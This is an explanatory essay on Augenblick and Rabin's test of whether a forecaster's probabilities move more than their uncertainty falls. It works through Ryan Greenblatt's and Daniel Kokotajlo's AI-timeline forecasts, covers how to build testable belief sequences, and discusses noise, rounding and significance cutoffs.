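# Testing whether one forecaster's beliefs about AI move too much

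## Why a rational forecast moves only as much as uncertainty falls

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence often publish probabilities, such as a 25% chance that some milestone arrives before 2029, and revise them as new models, benchmark results and arguments come out. Forecasters should revise, but a forecast can also move too much, swinging with the news while the forecaster gets no closer to knowing the answer. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test for this that uses only the published probabilities. Their 2019 paper, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, starts from a fact of probability theory: a rational person's beliefs move, on average, exactly as much as that person's uncertainty falls, provided one measures both in the right way.

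Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a convenient example. At the start of 2025 he gave about a 25% chance that AI would be able to automate all of AI research and development by the start of 2029. He treats that ability as a marker for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Progress that year was fast but lacked the large jumps he had thought plausible, and he cut the figure to about 15% in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). In April 2026 he raised it to a bit below 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). He also called his guesses there "pretty reflectively unstable".

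A reader of the 2025 post asked why the cut was not an overreaction to the release of a single model. This is hard to answer directly, because one would need to know everything Greenblatt had read and how much each item should have counted, which experts disagree about. But an outsider can see the forecasts, their dates and, eventually, the outcome.

### Odds and evidence

Probability here means degree of belief, from 0 (certain that the event will not happen) to 1 (certain that it will). A belief sequence is the series of dated probabilities that one forecaster gives to one fixed yes-or-no event. Greenblatt's is 25%, 15%, 30%, with the last figure rounded up.

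The standard account of how beliefs should respond to evidence is Bayesian updating, and it is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a belief of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. To update, one multiplies:

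new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to some AI milestone arriving by a fixed date, and a laboratory is about to report its newest model's test result. A good result has an 80% chance if the milestone will arrive in time and a 20% chance if it won't. (The numbers are Augenblick and Rabin's, and the laboratory is added as an illustration.) A good result then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which takes the odds from 1/4 to 1 and the belief to 50%. A bad result has a likelihood ratio of 1/4, which takes the odds to 1/16 and the belief to 1/17, or about 6%.

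How much a belief changes depends on its starting probability as well as on the evidence. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a probability of 20% to 50%, but one of 95% only to 98.7%.

### Today's belief is the average of tomorrow's

Before the laboratory reports, the forecaster can work out how likely each result is. A good result has probability 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, which leaves 0.68 for a bad one. The average of the two possible new beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.32 × 1/2 + 0.68 × 1/17 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, which equals the forecaster's current belief.

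A Bayesian's present belief always equals the average of her possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances. For any event and any list of possible findings, the chance of a finding multiplied by the belief in the event after that finding is the chance that both occur. Adding these products over the whole list gives the chance of the event, which is the present belief. Someone who is at 20% today and expects to be at 30% next month already has whatever reason would justify 30%, and should be at 30% now. A Bayesian's beliefs therefore form a martingale, which is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known now, is its present value.

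The averages here use the forecaster's own probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin also assume that the starting belief matches the real chance of the event, so an outsider who looked at many forecasts would find the same averages. A forecaster who starts from a mistaken belief can depart from these averages even while updating perfectly, which will matter a good deal for AI.

The martingale property requires the next change in a belief to average zero, but it doesn't limit the size of that change. The forecaster at 20% might learn the answer tomorrow, and would then move to 100% with probability one in five and to 0% otherwise. Or the day's news might be trivial and move the belief to 19% or 21% with equal probability. The average is 20% in both cases, so the property allows both, and a test of whether beliefs move too much has to compare their movement with something else.

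### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin compare movement with the reduction in uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a belief sequence. The uncertainty of a belief p is p(1 − p), the variance of an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Uncertainty reduction is starting uncertainty minus final uncertainty, so it is negative for someone who ends up less sure than at the start. Excess movement is movement minus uncertainty reduction.

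For Greenblatt's three figures the sums are short:

| Step | Movement | Uncertainty reduction | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 15% | 0.0100 | 0.0600 | −0.0500 |
| 15% to 30% | 0.0225 | −0.0825 | 0.1050 |
| Both steps | 0.0325 | −0.0225 | 0.0550 |

His belief moved, and he finished slightly less certain than he began, so his excess movement is positive. A rational forecaster's expected excess movement is zero, regardless of what the evidence is or how it arrives. The proof uses school algebra and the martingale property.

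Write p for the present belief and p′ for the next one. The excess movement of this one step is

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)]

Multiplying out gives p′² − 2pp′ + p² − p + p² + p′ − p′². The two p′² terms cancel and leave 2p² − 2pp′ − p + p′, which factors into

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

The expected excess movement of a step is the average of (2p − 1)(p − p′) over everything that might happen next. The present belief p is known, so 2p − 1 is a constant and comes outside the average. The average of p − p′ is zero because the expected value of p′ is p. The expected excess movement is therefore zero, whatever came before the step.

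A longer sequence is a string of such steps. Their movements add up to the total movement, and their uncertainty reductions add up to starting uncertainty minus final uncertainty, because the uncertainties in between cancel. So the equality holds between any two dates in a belief sequence.

A resolved sequence is one whose last entry is the known outcome, 0 or 1. Its final uncertainty is zero, so the expected movement over the whole sequence equals the uncertainty of the first belief. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% can expect total movement of 0.25, and one who starts at 10% can expect 0.09, however many times they update.

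### A tendency to drift back towards 50%

The product (2p − 1)(p − p′) is positive when a belief above 50% falls or a belief below 50% rises. Excess movement therefore builds up when a forecaster's beliefs tend to move back towards 50%, the point of greatest uncertainty. For example, if a forecaster is at 75% and their next belief averages 70%, that step adds 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 on average. Beliefs that tend to move away from 50% give a negative figure, meaning too little movement.

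A step counts for more the further from 50% it starts. Greenblatt's fall from 25% to 15% contributed −0.05, while his rise from 15% to 30% contributed 0.105. The second contribution was more than twice the size of the first, although the step was only 1.5 times as large.

A step that starts at exactly 50% adds nothing to the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty, because 2p − 1 is then zero. In Greenblatt's 2025 post, for example, his probability for the same milestone by the start of 2033 went from 50% to 45%, so movement and the fall in uncertainty were both 0.0025. The two would also have matched if he had moved to 5% or 95%. A forecaster who moved from 50% to 75% on every question would clearly violate the martingale property, since anyone could predict the direction of the next change, but Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that their test would not reject such a record.

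Other tests miss other errors. If beliefs are a martingale, nothing in the past predicts the next change, so the product of that change and any quantity computed from the beliefs so far has an expected value of zero. The movement test multiplies the change by 2p − 1. The test for autocorrelation uses the previous change instead, to check whether each change tends to continue or reverse the one before. Augenblick and Rabin concede that the autocorrelation test would probably be better at catching someone who overreacts to news and corrects the error in the very next period. One advantage of the movement test is that it doesn't require deciding how long a reversal should take, which is useful with people who publish their probabilities at irregular intervals.

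### Two coins

One of Augenblick and Rabin's examples is small enough to check by hand. Someone watches two tosses of a fair coin and reports, before the first toss and after each one, the probability that both come up heads. The first report is 25%. Four sequences of tosses are possible, each with probability one quarter:

| Tosses | Beliefs | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
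| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, and the starting uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4, also 3/16.

No single run of the coins produces movement of exactly 3/16. Half the time this perfectly rational observer's beliefs move 1/8 more than uncertainty falls, and half the time they move 1/8 less. Greenblatt's excess of 0.055 is therefore unremarkable on its own. A separate calculation is needed to determine how large the excess in a single sequence must be before luck stops being a plausible explanation.

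Suppose instead that someone tosses both coins out of sight and then uncovers them together. The belief jumps from 25% to 100% with probability one quarter, a movement of 9/16, and otherwise drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The expected movement is again 3/16, even though the news arrives all at once instead of in two parts.

### Why the changes have to be squared

If movement were measured by adding up the plain sizes of the changes, which may seem more natural, the expected total would depend on how the information was delivered. Under this measure, going from 25% to 50% and then to 0% counts as 75 percentage points. When the coins are tossed in turn, the total is 75 points if the first toss is heads and 25 if it is tails, which averages 50. When both coins appear together, the average is only 37.5, even though the starting belief and the information are the same. A critic using this measure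 would have to know how the news reached the forecaster, and outsiders usually don't.

A rational belief can move further in total when it updates more often. Augenblick and Rabin describe evidence that moves a rational belief up or down by one small fixed step, with equal chances each time. If the belief starts at 50% and each step is one percentage point, it takes 2,500 steps on average to reach 0% or 100%, so it moves 2,500 points in total. With half-point steps, it takes 10,000 steps and moves 5,000 points. There is no limit to this total if the steps are small enough. But the squared changes add up to the starting uncertainty of 0.25 in both cases: 2,500 × 0.01² = 0.25 and 10,000 × 0.005² = 0.25.

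Mertens and Zamir (1977) worked out in *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale* how fast the plain total of absolute changes in belief can grow. With n updates, the largest expected total is roughly proportional to the square root of n. For a belief that starts at 50%, the constant is about 0.4, so a rational forecaster's probability could move a total of about 400 percentage points on average over 100 updates.

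Because the changes are squared, slow changes add little to measured movement. A single jump from 50% to 100% is a movement of 0.25, while the same rise in fifty steps of one point comes to 0.005. Information theory offers another way to measure both quantities, with Kullback–Leibler divergence for movement and Shannon entropy for uncertainty, and expected movement again equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin preferred squares mainly because the formulas are transparent and economists already know them.

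### Earlier appearances of the equality

The equality is older than the test. According to Augenblick and Rabin, Mertens and Zamir mentioned it in a footnote without comment. They were studying the sum of the absolute changes, which mattered for the theory of repeated games in which some players know more than others.

Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) reached the same equality by a different route in *Suspense and Surprise*, a study of how a novelist or a sports league should release information to keep a rational audience excited. They reasoned that successive changes in a martingale are uncorrelated, so the variances of the changes add up to the variance of the total change, which is fixed by the starting belief. An author therefore has what they call a "budget of variance". A mystery writer can use it in the first chapter or the last but cannot increase it, and in their model a writer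 who wants the most suspense spreads it evenly over the book. They also note that a 2012 draft by Augenblick and Rabin had pointed out the same feature and used it to build a test of rationality.

That use is Augenblick and Rabin's main contribution, and they knew of nobody who had tried it before. Economists had long tested whether prices move too much. Robert Shiller, for example, found in 1981 that dividends varied too little to explain the variation in stock prices. Such tests need a theory of what prices should depend on, whereas the movement test checks a set of beliefs only against itself. Augenblick and Rabin supplied the statistics for the movement test, worked out how several common errors of judgement affect its result, and applied it to human forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published their paper, Augenblick and Rabin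 (2021).

### The question of repeated counting

Repeated counting means updating more than once on the same evidence. It can happen at one moment, when a forecaster treats five commentaries on one benchmark result as five separate results, or over time, when the forecaster updates on the result in March and again in June after hearing it discussed.

The forecaster who was at 20% before the laboratory's report should go to 50% after a good result. Counting that result twice multiplies the odds by 16 instead of 4 and takes the belief to 80%, which is further than the evidence warrants. Double counting can therefore cause excess movement, but so can other errors, such as giving one's earlier belief too little weight. The formula (2p − 1)(p − p′) uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, and contains no information about what the forecaster read or whether any of it was new. If the published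 probabilities of someone like Greenblatt did move too much, that alone would not show that the forecaster had counted the same evidence more than once.

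## Turning public statements into a sequence that can be tested

The movement test takes nothing from a forecaster except probabilities and their dates, so a mistake in either goes straight into the result. Few people who forecast AI keep a tidy list of both. They name a year in an interview, give a percentage in a blog post and say "probably" on a podcast, and the event often changes between one statement and the next. Preparing such a record takes five steps:

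1. Fix one yes-or-no event with a calendar date, such as "AI can do all AI research and development before 1 January 2029".
2. Collect every probability the forecaster gave to that event, with the date on which the forecaster held it.
3. Discard statements that contain no number.
4. Mark each change in the definition of the event, or in the conditions attached to it, and end the sequence there.
5. If the event has happened or its date has passed, add the outcome as a final 1 or 0.

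Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts are good material for practice. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his forecasts from 2018 to January 2026, most with quotations. Few forecasters have a longer public record, but very little of it is in a form that can be tested yet.

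### Which statements to keep

The event needs a calendar date because a phrase like "within three years" sets a different deadline each time someone repeats it. In February 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he expected to need his money within three years, "because that's about when we get to 50% chance of AGI". That amounts to 50% by about February 2027. If he had repeated the sentence a year later, the date would have been February 2028, so the two statements would not belong in one sequence.

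The date of a belief can differ from the date of the statement. Kokotajlo's forecast for August 2021 comes from a later remark about what he had thought when he wrote a particular story. Recollections are weaker evidence than forecasts written down at the time, partly because people may remember their old views as closer to their present ones than they were, which would make their beliefs appear to have moved less. Dates can also be wrong. One entry in the list has Kokotajlo joining OpenAI in early 2022 and another in late 2022.

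Statements without numbers have to be excluded, however informative they seem. Before 2018, Kokotajlo thought AGI within his lifetime was a plausible possibility, which could mean 10% or 60%. An analyst who recorded this as 30% would be adding their own guess to the sequence, and the test would then measure the movement of that guess. Inequalities cause the same problem. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 2026) reported that Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion yielding AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at "higher than 50%", which could mean 51% or 90%.

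Second-hand figures need checking against the original. After the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, several newspapers compared the year the group had earlier thought most likely with a new median (the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance). Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out, so mistaking the year in the title for his median turns a later revision of about two and a half years into one of three and a half, which roughly doubles its square. Some of the newspapers also presented the model's default output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used a colleague's settings. The group distinguishes its model's output from its members' "all-things-considered" forecasts, which adjust that output by judgement, and only the latter are beliefs in the sense the test requires.

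### Why median dates cannot be tested alone

Most entries in Kokotajlo's list are median arrival years, so the probability is always 50% and only the deadline changes. A belief sequence needs a probability that can change over time for one fixed deadline.

Treating the years themselves as the sequence and adding up their squared changes does not work, as Augenblick and Rabin explain. They consider a forecaster who reports the expected value of some quantity, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. Their Proposition 4 states that for any sequence of expected values, however wild, and any probability below 1, some rational forecaster would report that sequence with at least that probability.

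Their example is an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If the quantity can only be 0 or 1, the expected value is a probability, and a rational forecaster would almost never produce such a sequence. Suppose instead that the quantity can range from minus ten billion to ten billion. A forecaster at 0.99 might then have a chance of about one in ten billion of learning that the answer is ten billion. To keep the average at 0.99, the expected value must otherwise fall to about 0.01. From there, a similar chance of learning that the answer is minus ten billion makes a rise back to 0.99 nearly certain. A rational forecaster could therefore be almost sure to make all hundred bounces.

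The same reasoning applies to falling arrival dates. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 may have a 99% chance of moving to 2040 after the next piece of news and a 1% chance of moving to 3040, since the average is still 2050. Rises are more constrained because AGI cannot arrive in the past. Someone who in 2026 expects AGI in 2030, four years away, can have at most a one-in-six chance that the next piece of news will move their estimate to 24 or more years away, because a sixth of 24 is already four. This limit does not apply to Kokotajlo's large revisions, which were all falls.

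An arrival year alone doesn't show how spread out the forecaster's beliefs are, and the test needs that spread. Before any piece of news, the variance of the arrival date equals the average variance that will remain afterwards plus the variance of the coming change in the expected date. That change averages zero, so its variance is its expected square. The expected squared change therefore equals the expected fall in variance, which is Augenblick and Rabin's Proposition 5. The equality for probabilities is the special case where the outcome can only be 0 or 1. The variance is then p(1 − p), so the probability alone determines the variance.

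A median doesn't show how uncertain a forecaster is, as two forecasts from the AI Futures Project illustrate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Halstead's was January 2029. Both gave a 10% chance of arrival by January 2027, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030 and Halstead by January 2050. A two-year change in the median would therefore be large relative to Kokotajlo's uncertainty but small relative to Halstead's.

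Medians also need not form a martingale, even for a perfect Bayesian. Suppose someone gives 45% to AGI in 2030 and 55% to AGI in 2060, so her median is 2060. Next month's news will move the 45% to either 60% or 30%, with equal chances. Her median will then be 2030 or 2060, which averages 2045. She can therefore predict today that it will fall by 15 years on average, even though she has made no mistake. Expected years avoid this problem, but anyone who gives some probability to AGI never arriving has no finite expected year.

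### Kokotajlo's medians from 2018 to 2026

Despite those warnings, the arithmetic is useful because it shows how much depends on the spread. When a forecast gives only a year, the AI Futures Project uses the middle of that year, so "2030" becomes 2030.5. The table does the same and treats the medians as expected values.

| Date of forecast | Event forecast | Median | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
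| 2018 | Human–machine intelligence parity | 2070.5 | |
| Early 2020 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050.5 | 400 |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030.5 | 400 |
| August 2021 | "AI timelines" | 2029.5 | 1 |
| December 2022 | "Timelines" | 2027.5 | 4 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028.5 | 1 |
| August 2025 | AGI | 2030.0 | 2.25 |
| November 2025 | Unspecified | 2030.5 | 0.25 |
| January 2026 | AGI, as top-expert-dominating AI | 2030.95 | 0.20 |

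The total is about 809 squared years, of which 800 come from the two revisions in 2020. Whether that is too much depends on how uncertain Kokotajlo was in 2018. By Proposition 5, the expected total is his variance in 2018 minus his variance in January 2026. If his standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was 30 years at the start and 10 years at the end, the expected total is 900 − 100 = 800, almost exactly the actual total.

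Thirty years is a modest spread for someone who thought AGI was probably half a century away. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave 30% to human–machine parity by 2040. If he thought parity had the same chance of arriving each year until it arrived, that 30% would imply a standard deviation of about 62 years. A forecaster with a standard deviation of only 15 years in 2018 would have expected movement of at most 225 squared years, and the same medians would have moved at least 3.6 times that much. The calculation therefore gives no reason to suspect excess movement, but it doesn't rule it out, because the result depends on how spread out his 2018 forecast was, which the medians don't show.

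The two early medians are also guesses. Kokotajlo reported a 30% chance by 2040 in 2018 and a 40% chance by 2040 in early 2020. The AI Futures Project suggests that these figures mean "maybe something like" medians of 2070 and 2050. If the chance were equal in every year, the medians would be about 2061 and 2047, and the squared change would be about 190 instead of 400.

The original percentages are more useful than the medians derived from them because they refer to one event and one deadline. They form a belief sequence of 30% then 40%, with movement of 0.01 and excess movement of 0.04. When converted to medians, this ten-percentage-point revision accounts for half of the 809 squared years.

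Using the middle of the year hardly affects the large steps but matters for the recent ones. When Kokotajlo moved from "2027" to "2028" in February 2025, the true change could have been anywhere from a few weeks to nearly two years, so its square could be anywhere from almost 0 to almost 4.

Kokotajlo revised his forecasts again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, his median for top-expert-dominating AI moved about a year and a half earlier, to around the middle of 2029. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028, which puts the median close to the start of that year. Each of these revisions adds only about 2 to the total of 809, but they were not small by the standards of 2026. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder also moved about a year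 and a half earlier in April, and by August 80% of his probability for that milestone lay within three and a quarter years.

A published probability curve solves most of these problems, because it shows the chance of arrival before any fixed date. The AI Futures Project has published such curves for its 2026 forecasts. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one reader read the April curve as giving about a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by July 2029. Another asked for a chart of how the whole distribution had changed over time, which is the kind of record the test needs. If a forecaster publishes only a few percentiles, the analyst has to interpolate the probability for dates in between, and should say so.

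### When the event changes but the label stays

The AI Futures Project presents Kokotajlo's medians as one history of AGI forecasts, but the wording of the event changes repeatedly. In 2018 and early 2020 he answered questions about human-level machine intelligence. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030, which need not coincide with the arrival of AGI. In November 2023 his median was 2027 for when AI could automate 99% of 2023's fully remote jobs. An April 2025 statement was about an "intelligence explosion". The current definition is top-expert-dominating AI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

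Some of these changes matter less than they appear to. According to the group, Kokotajlo understood the 2018 question as referring to something like top-expert-dominating AI, even though the question could resolve earlier. The step from human-level intelligence to the point of no return is harder to defend. It accounts for 400 of the 809 squared years, and nobody can tell how much of it was a change of mind. Another 400 come from the guessed medians, so almost none of the total comes from a pair of comparable forecasts that Kokotajlo made himself.

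The more recent record offers many chances to make the same mistake. In an interview recorded in July 2026 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research and development was the end of 2028. Someone who placed that figure after his April median for top-expert-dominating AI would record a change of half a year, although he may not have changed his mind at all. In November Lifland and colleagues focused on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that would lead a company to prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had earlier given it a 50% chance before 2029. The summary of their post states that they all think it will "likely" arrive in 2027, which gives no numerical probability and uses a different deadline. The post's range of 35–65% for top-expert-dominating AI is a joint statement by a team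 of six, so it can't be an entry in Kokotajlo's sequence either.

The conditions a forecast assumes can change while its definition stays the same. For example, in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues announced that their forecasts now assume AI progress goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, though some of the group had in practice assumed there would be none.

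Adding a condition to a forecast can change the number even if the forecaster has learned nothing. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that AI progresses at full speed, a 50% chance of AGI by a certain date if it does, and no chance by then if it doesn't. Her unconditional forecast is 40% and her conditional forecast is 50%. Switching from the first to the second adds (2 × 0.4 − 1)(0.4 − 0.5) = 0.02 to her excess movement. A conditional forecast also can be checked only if its condition holds. If governments slow AI down, nobody will find out whether full-speed progress would have led to AGI by that date.

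The remedy is to end one sequence at the change and start another. This loses the step across the change but keeps the forecasts on either side, because the equality between movement and uncertainty reduction holds between any two dates. If the forecaster gives probabilities for both the old and the new event on the same day, we can avoid losing that step by ending the old sequence with the old event's probability and starting the new sequence with the new event's.

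### Gaps in the record and the choice of when to publish

Forecasters think about AI far more often than they publish, so any public sequence leaves out most of their beliefs, but this does not bias the test. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, someone's beliefs run 40%, 60%, 70%, 40%, 20%, and an outsider sees only 40%, 70%, 20%. A rational person would have reported the visible sequence if the news had come in two larger batches, and the test allows news to come in any size. Gaps can still change the measured movement in a particular sequence a good deal, here from 0.18 to 0.34. But they raise it in some sequences and lower it in others, and the expected difference between movement and uncertainty reduction stays at zero. The same holds for a forecaster who misses some of the news.

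Augenblick and Rabin note that the equality holds even when forecasters choose when to publish, provided the sequence runs to the known outcome. Someone might post an update only after a large change of mind, or only when the change makes a good story. But that decision can depend only on what the forecaster knows at the time, so it can't select for how beliefs will change afterwards. The final move to 0 or 1 then includes any change the forecaster left unpublished.

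Selective publication can distort the test when the outcome is still unknown and the sequence stops at the latest report before today. The forecaster from the previous section was at 20% before a laboratory's test result. A good result, with probability 0.32, takes her to 50%, and a bad one takes her to about 6%. Suppose she publishes only after good results. In 32% of cases an outsider sees her go from 20% to 50%, which is an excess of 0.18. In the other 68% the outsider sees only the original 20%, so the excess is zero. The average excess is 0.32 × 0.18, or about 0.058, even though she is rational. Her unpublished falls would have contributed −0.058 and brought the average to zero. Once the outcome is known, the sequences that jump straight from 20% to 0% or 100% offset the excess instead.

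Kokotajlo's 2026 updates illustrate both kinds of timing. In April the AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter. The next update came late, in mid-August, because the group had been busy with other publications, a reason unrelated to which way the forecasts moved. The November update came less than three months later because the group thought the new evidence was urgent. If the record ends there, its last entry is a report that was published because the forecasts had moved sharply. It would be better to end with the forecaster's answer to a direct question, asked on a day the forecaster did not choose.

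Adding the outcome to the sequence as a final 0 or 1 also helps the test detect many records in which the reported beliefs would make sense for a different event. The test can't detect these from the beliefs alone. This check is not yet available for forecasts about AI in 2028 or 2030.

### Noise and rounding

Published probabilities are also imprecise. A forecaster who believes 33% may write 30% one month and 35% the next. Random errors like this always increase measured excess movement, and the size of the bias is easy to calculate.

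Let the reported belief be p + e, where p is the true belief and e is an error that averages zero. Let the next report be p′ + e′. The excess movement of the step was (2p − 1)(p − p′) for the true beliefs. For the reported ones it is

(2p − 1 + 2e)(p − p′ + e − e′)

If the errors are unrelated to the beliefs and to each other, every product that contains a single error, or two different errors, averages zero. For a rational forecaster, (2p − 1)(p − p′) also averages zero. The remaining term, 2e², averages 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the error, so each step adds twice the error variance to expected excess movement.

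Errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points have a variance of 0.0025, so they add 0.005 to measured movement at each update, or 0.1 over twenty updates. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% and forecasts until the question resolves has an expected movement of 0.25, so the noise would make their beliefs seem to move 40% too much.

Augenblick and Rabin found much smaller effects in simulations. Their simulated forecaster starts at 50%, receives twenty signals that are each correct 75% of the time, and then learns the answer. They measured noise by the width of the range containing 95% of the reports when the true belief is 50%. In separate simulations, they rounded the beliefs instead of adding noise. The table gives the normalized excess movement, which is average movement divided by average uncertainty reduction and should be 1 for a rational forecaster.

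| Percentage points | Noise with a 95% range this wide | Rounding to the nearest multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.998 |
| 2 | | 0.999 |
| 5 | 1.006 | 1.001 |
| 10 | 1.022 | 1.094 |
| 20 | 1.084 | |

A range 20 points wide corresponds to a standard deviation of about five points, but the simulated excess is 8% rather than 40%, mainly because the simulated beliefs soon approach 0% or 100%. Errors there have to be small because a probability can't go outside those limits. Forecasts about AI can stay between 20% and 60% for years, so their noise bias is likely to be closer to the full 2σ² per step than these simulations suggest.

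Rounding can raise or lower the normalized figure. When Augenblick and Rabin varied the strength of the signals and rounded to the nearest 5%, the figure ranged from 0.986 to 1.050. Most public AI forecasts are multiples of five or ten, so a result of 1.05 from such a record is little evidence that the forecaster's beliefs move too much.

Some noise is real movement in a forecaster's beliefs rather than measurement error. In the comments on the April update on LessWrong, one person gave a median for the full automation of AI research and compared it with the AI Futures Project's medians, then withdrew the comparison, mostly because they had thought more carefully about the question. If a forecaster's real beliefs change like this without new evidence, the movement departs from Bayesian updating, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest that a test should perhaps detect it rather than remove it. The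 published numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether a belief changed or a steady belief was reported carelessly.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, devised a correction for measurement noise. They tested language models that choose chemistry and biology experiments, and measured the models' beliefs imprecisely, by having a second model read the written reasoning and assign probabilities. An error in one report affects two consecutive changes. If the March report is too high by accident, the change from February to March is too large and the change from March to April is too small by the same amount. The product of the two changes therefore averages −σ² for a rational forecaster, whose true changes are uncorrelated, where σ² is the variance of the measurement error. Akke and colleagues multiply the average product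 by −2 to estimate the bias per step, then subtract that estimate from the measured excess. If the estimate is negative, they set it to zero.

They checked the method on 300 simulated runs of a rational agent with noise added to its beliefs. The uncorrected excess was 0.0241 per step, close to the 0.0250 that the formula predicts. After the correction it was −0.0013, and the 95% confidence interval included zero.

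The method needs a long record, as Ryan Greenblatt's three forecasts of 25%, 15% and 30% show. His two changes were −0.10 and +0.15, and their product is −0.015. The estimated bias is therefore 0.03 per step, or 0.06 over two steps, which is more than his entire excess movement of 0.055. But this treats his change of direction as a reporting error with a standard deviation of about 12 points, which is hard to believe of someone who explained both revisions at length. A forecaster who overreacts to news and corrects the mistake in the next report produces the same negative product, so the correction can remove the error that the test is meant to detect. Setting negative noise estimates to zero also adds bias in short records. Even when there is no noise, chance will sometimes produce a positive estimate, and no negative estimates remain to offset it.

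For a single forecaster, it is safer to measure the noise directly, for example by asking for the same probability twice in different words and comparing the answers. If that isn't possible, dividing the excess by twice the number of steps and taking the square root gives how large the errors would have to be to explain the whole excess. For Greenblatt, they would again have to be about 12 points.

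## Testing a single sequence before the outcome is known

Ryan Greenblatt's three forecasts had excess movement of 0.055, which could easily be luck in a single sequence. Augenblick and Rabin calculated how much movement is too much to attribute to luck when the outcome is known. Their equality between movement and uncertainty reduction also gives a limit for questions that are still open, which most AI forecasts are about.

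### Cutoffs for a resolved sequence

Let u be the uncertainty of the first belief. A rational forecaster's total movement over a resolved sequence averages u. Since movement is never negative, Markov's inequality implies that it reaches u/δ with probability at most δ. If the probability were higher, the sequences that reached u/δ would alone bring the average above δ × u/δ = u.

For a forecaster who starts at 50%, u is 0.25. With δ at 5%, the cutoff is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so total movement of 5 or more is grounds for rejecting rational updating at the usual 5% level. The table gives this cutoff and three lower ones.

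| What the 5% cutoff rests on | Start at 50% | Start at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average movement | 5 | 1.8 |
| Average and variance of movement | 2.69 | 1.64 |
| A longer proof that splits the sequence | 2.07 | |
| Numerical search, not proved | 1.31 | |

The second row uses a limit on how much movement can vary from one sequence to another. Augenblick and Rabin prove that its variance is at most u(3/2 − u). The one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality then limits how often movement can exceed its average by a given amount, and the cutoff becomes

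u + √(u(3/2 − u)) × √((1 − δ)/δ)

For a starting belief of 50%, this cutoff is 0.25 + 0.559 × 4.36 = 2.69. The improvement is smaller for a starting belief of 10%, and below about 8% the simple cutoff is lower.

The idea behind the third row is easiest to see in a proof that 4 is a valid cutoff. By the simple bound, a forecaster who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 8 chance of reaching movement of 2. One update adds at most 1, so movement is still below 3 when it first reaches 2, and the forecaster needs more than 1 further unit to reach 4. The expected movement from that point on equals the remaining uncertainty, which is at most 0.25, so the chance of another whole unit is at most 1 in 4. Multiplying the two bounds shows that the chance of reaching 4 is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Augenblick and Rabin used a more complicated argument to lower the cutoff to 2.065. They think the true value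 is close to 1.31, based on numerical calculations.

All these cutoffs are set for the pattern of news that makes large movement most likely. Ordinary news produces much less movement. Augenblick and Rabin simulated a forecaster who starts at 50% and receives a long series of independent signals, each correct 75% of the time. Only 5% of those sequences had movement above about 0.65, and 0.2% reached 1.31. An analyst who knew that a forecaster's news took this form could use the lower cutoff of about 0.65, but nobody knows that about news on AI.

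### A bound for open questions

A forecast about 2036 has no final 0 or 1 yet. We can still test it, using a consequence of the published equality:

1. The equality holds from any point in a sequence onwards. Whatever has happened so far, the expected movement of the next step equals the expected fall in uncertainty.
2. Add the movement so far to the present uncertainty. At the next step the first part is expected to grow by exactly as much as the second part is expected to shrink, so the expected next value of the sum is its present value. The sum is a martingale.
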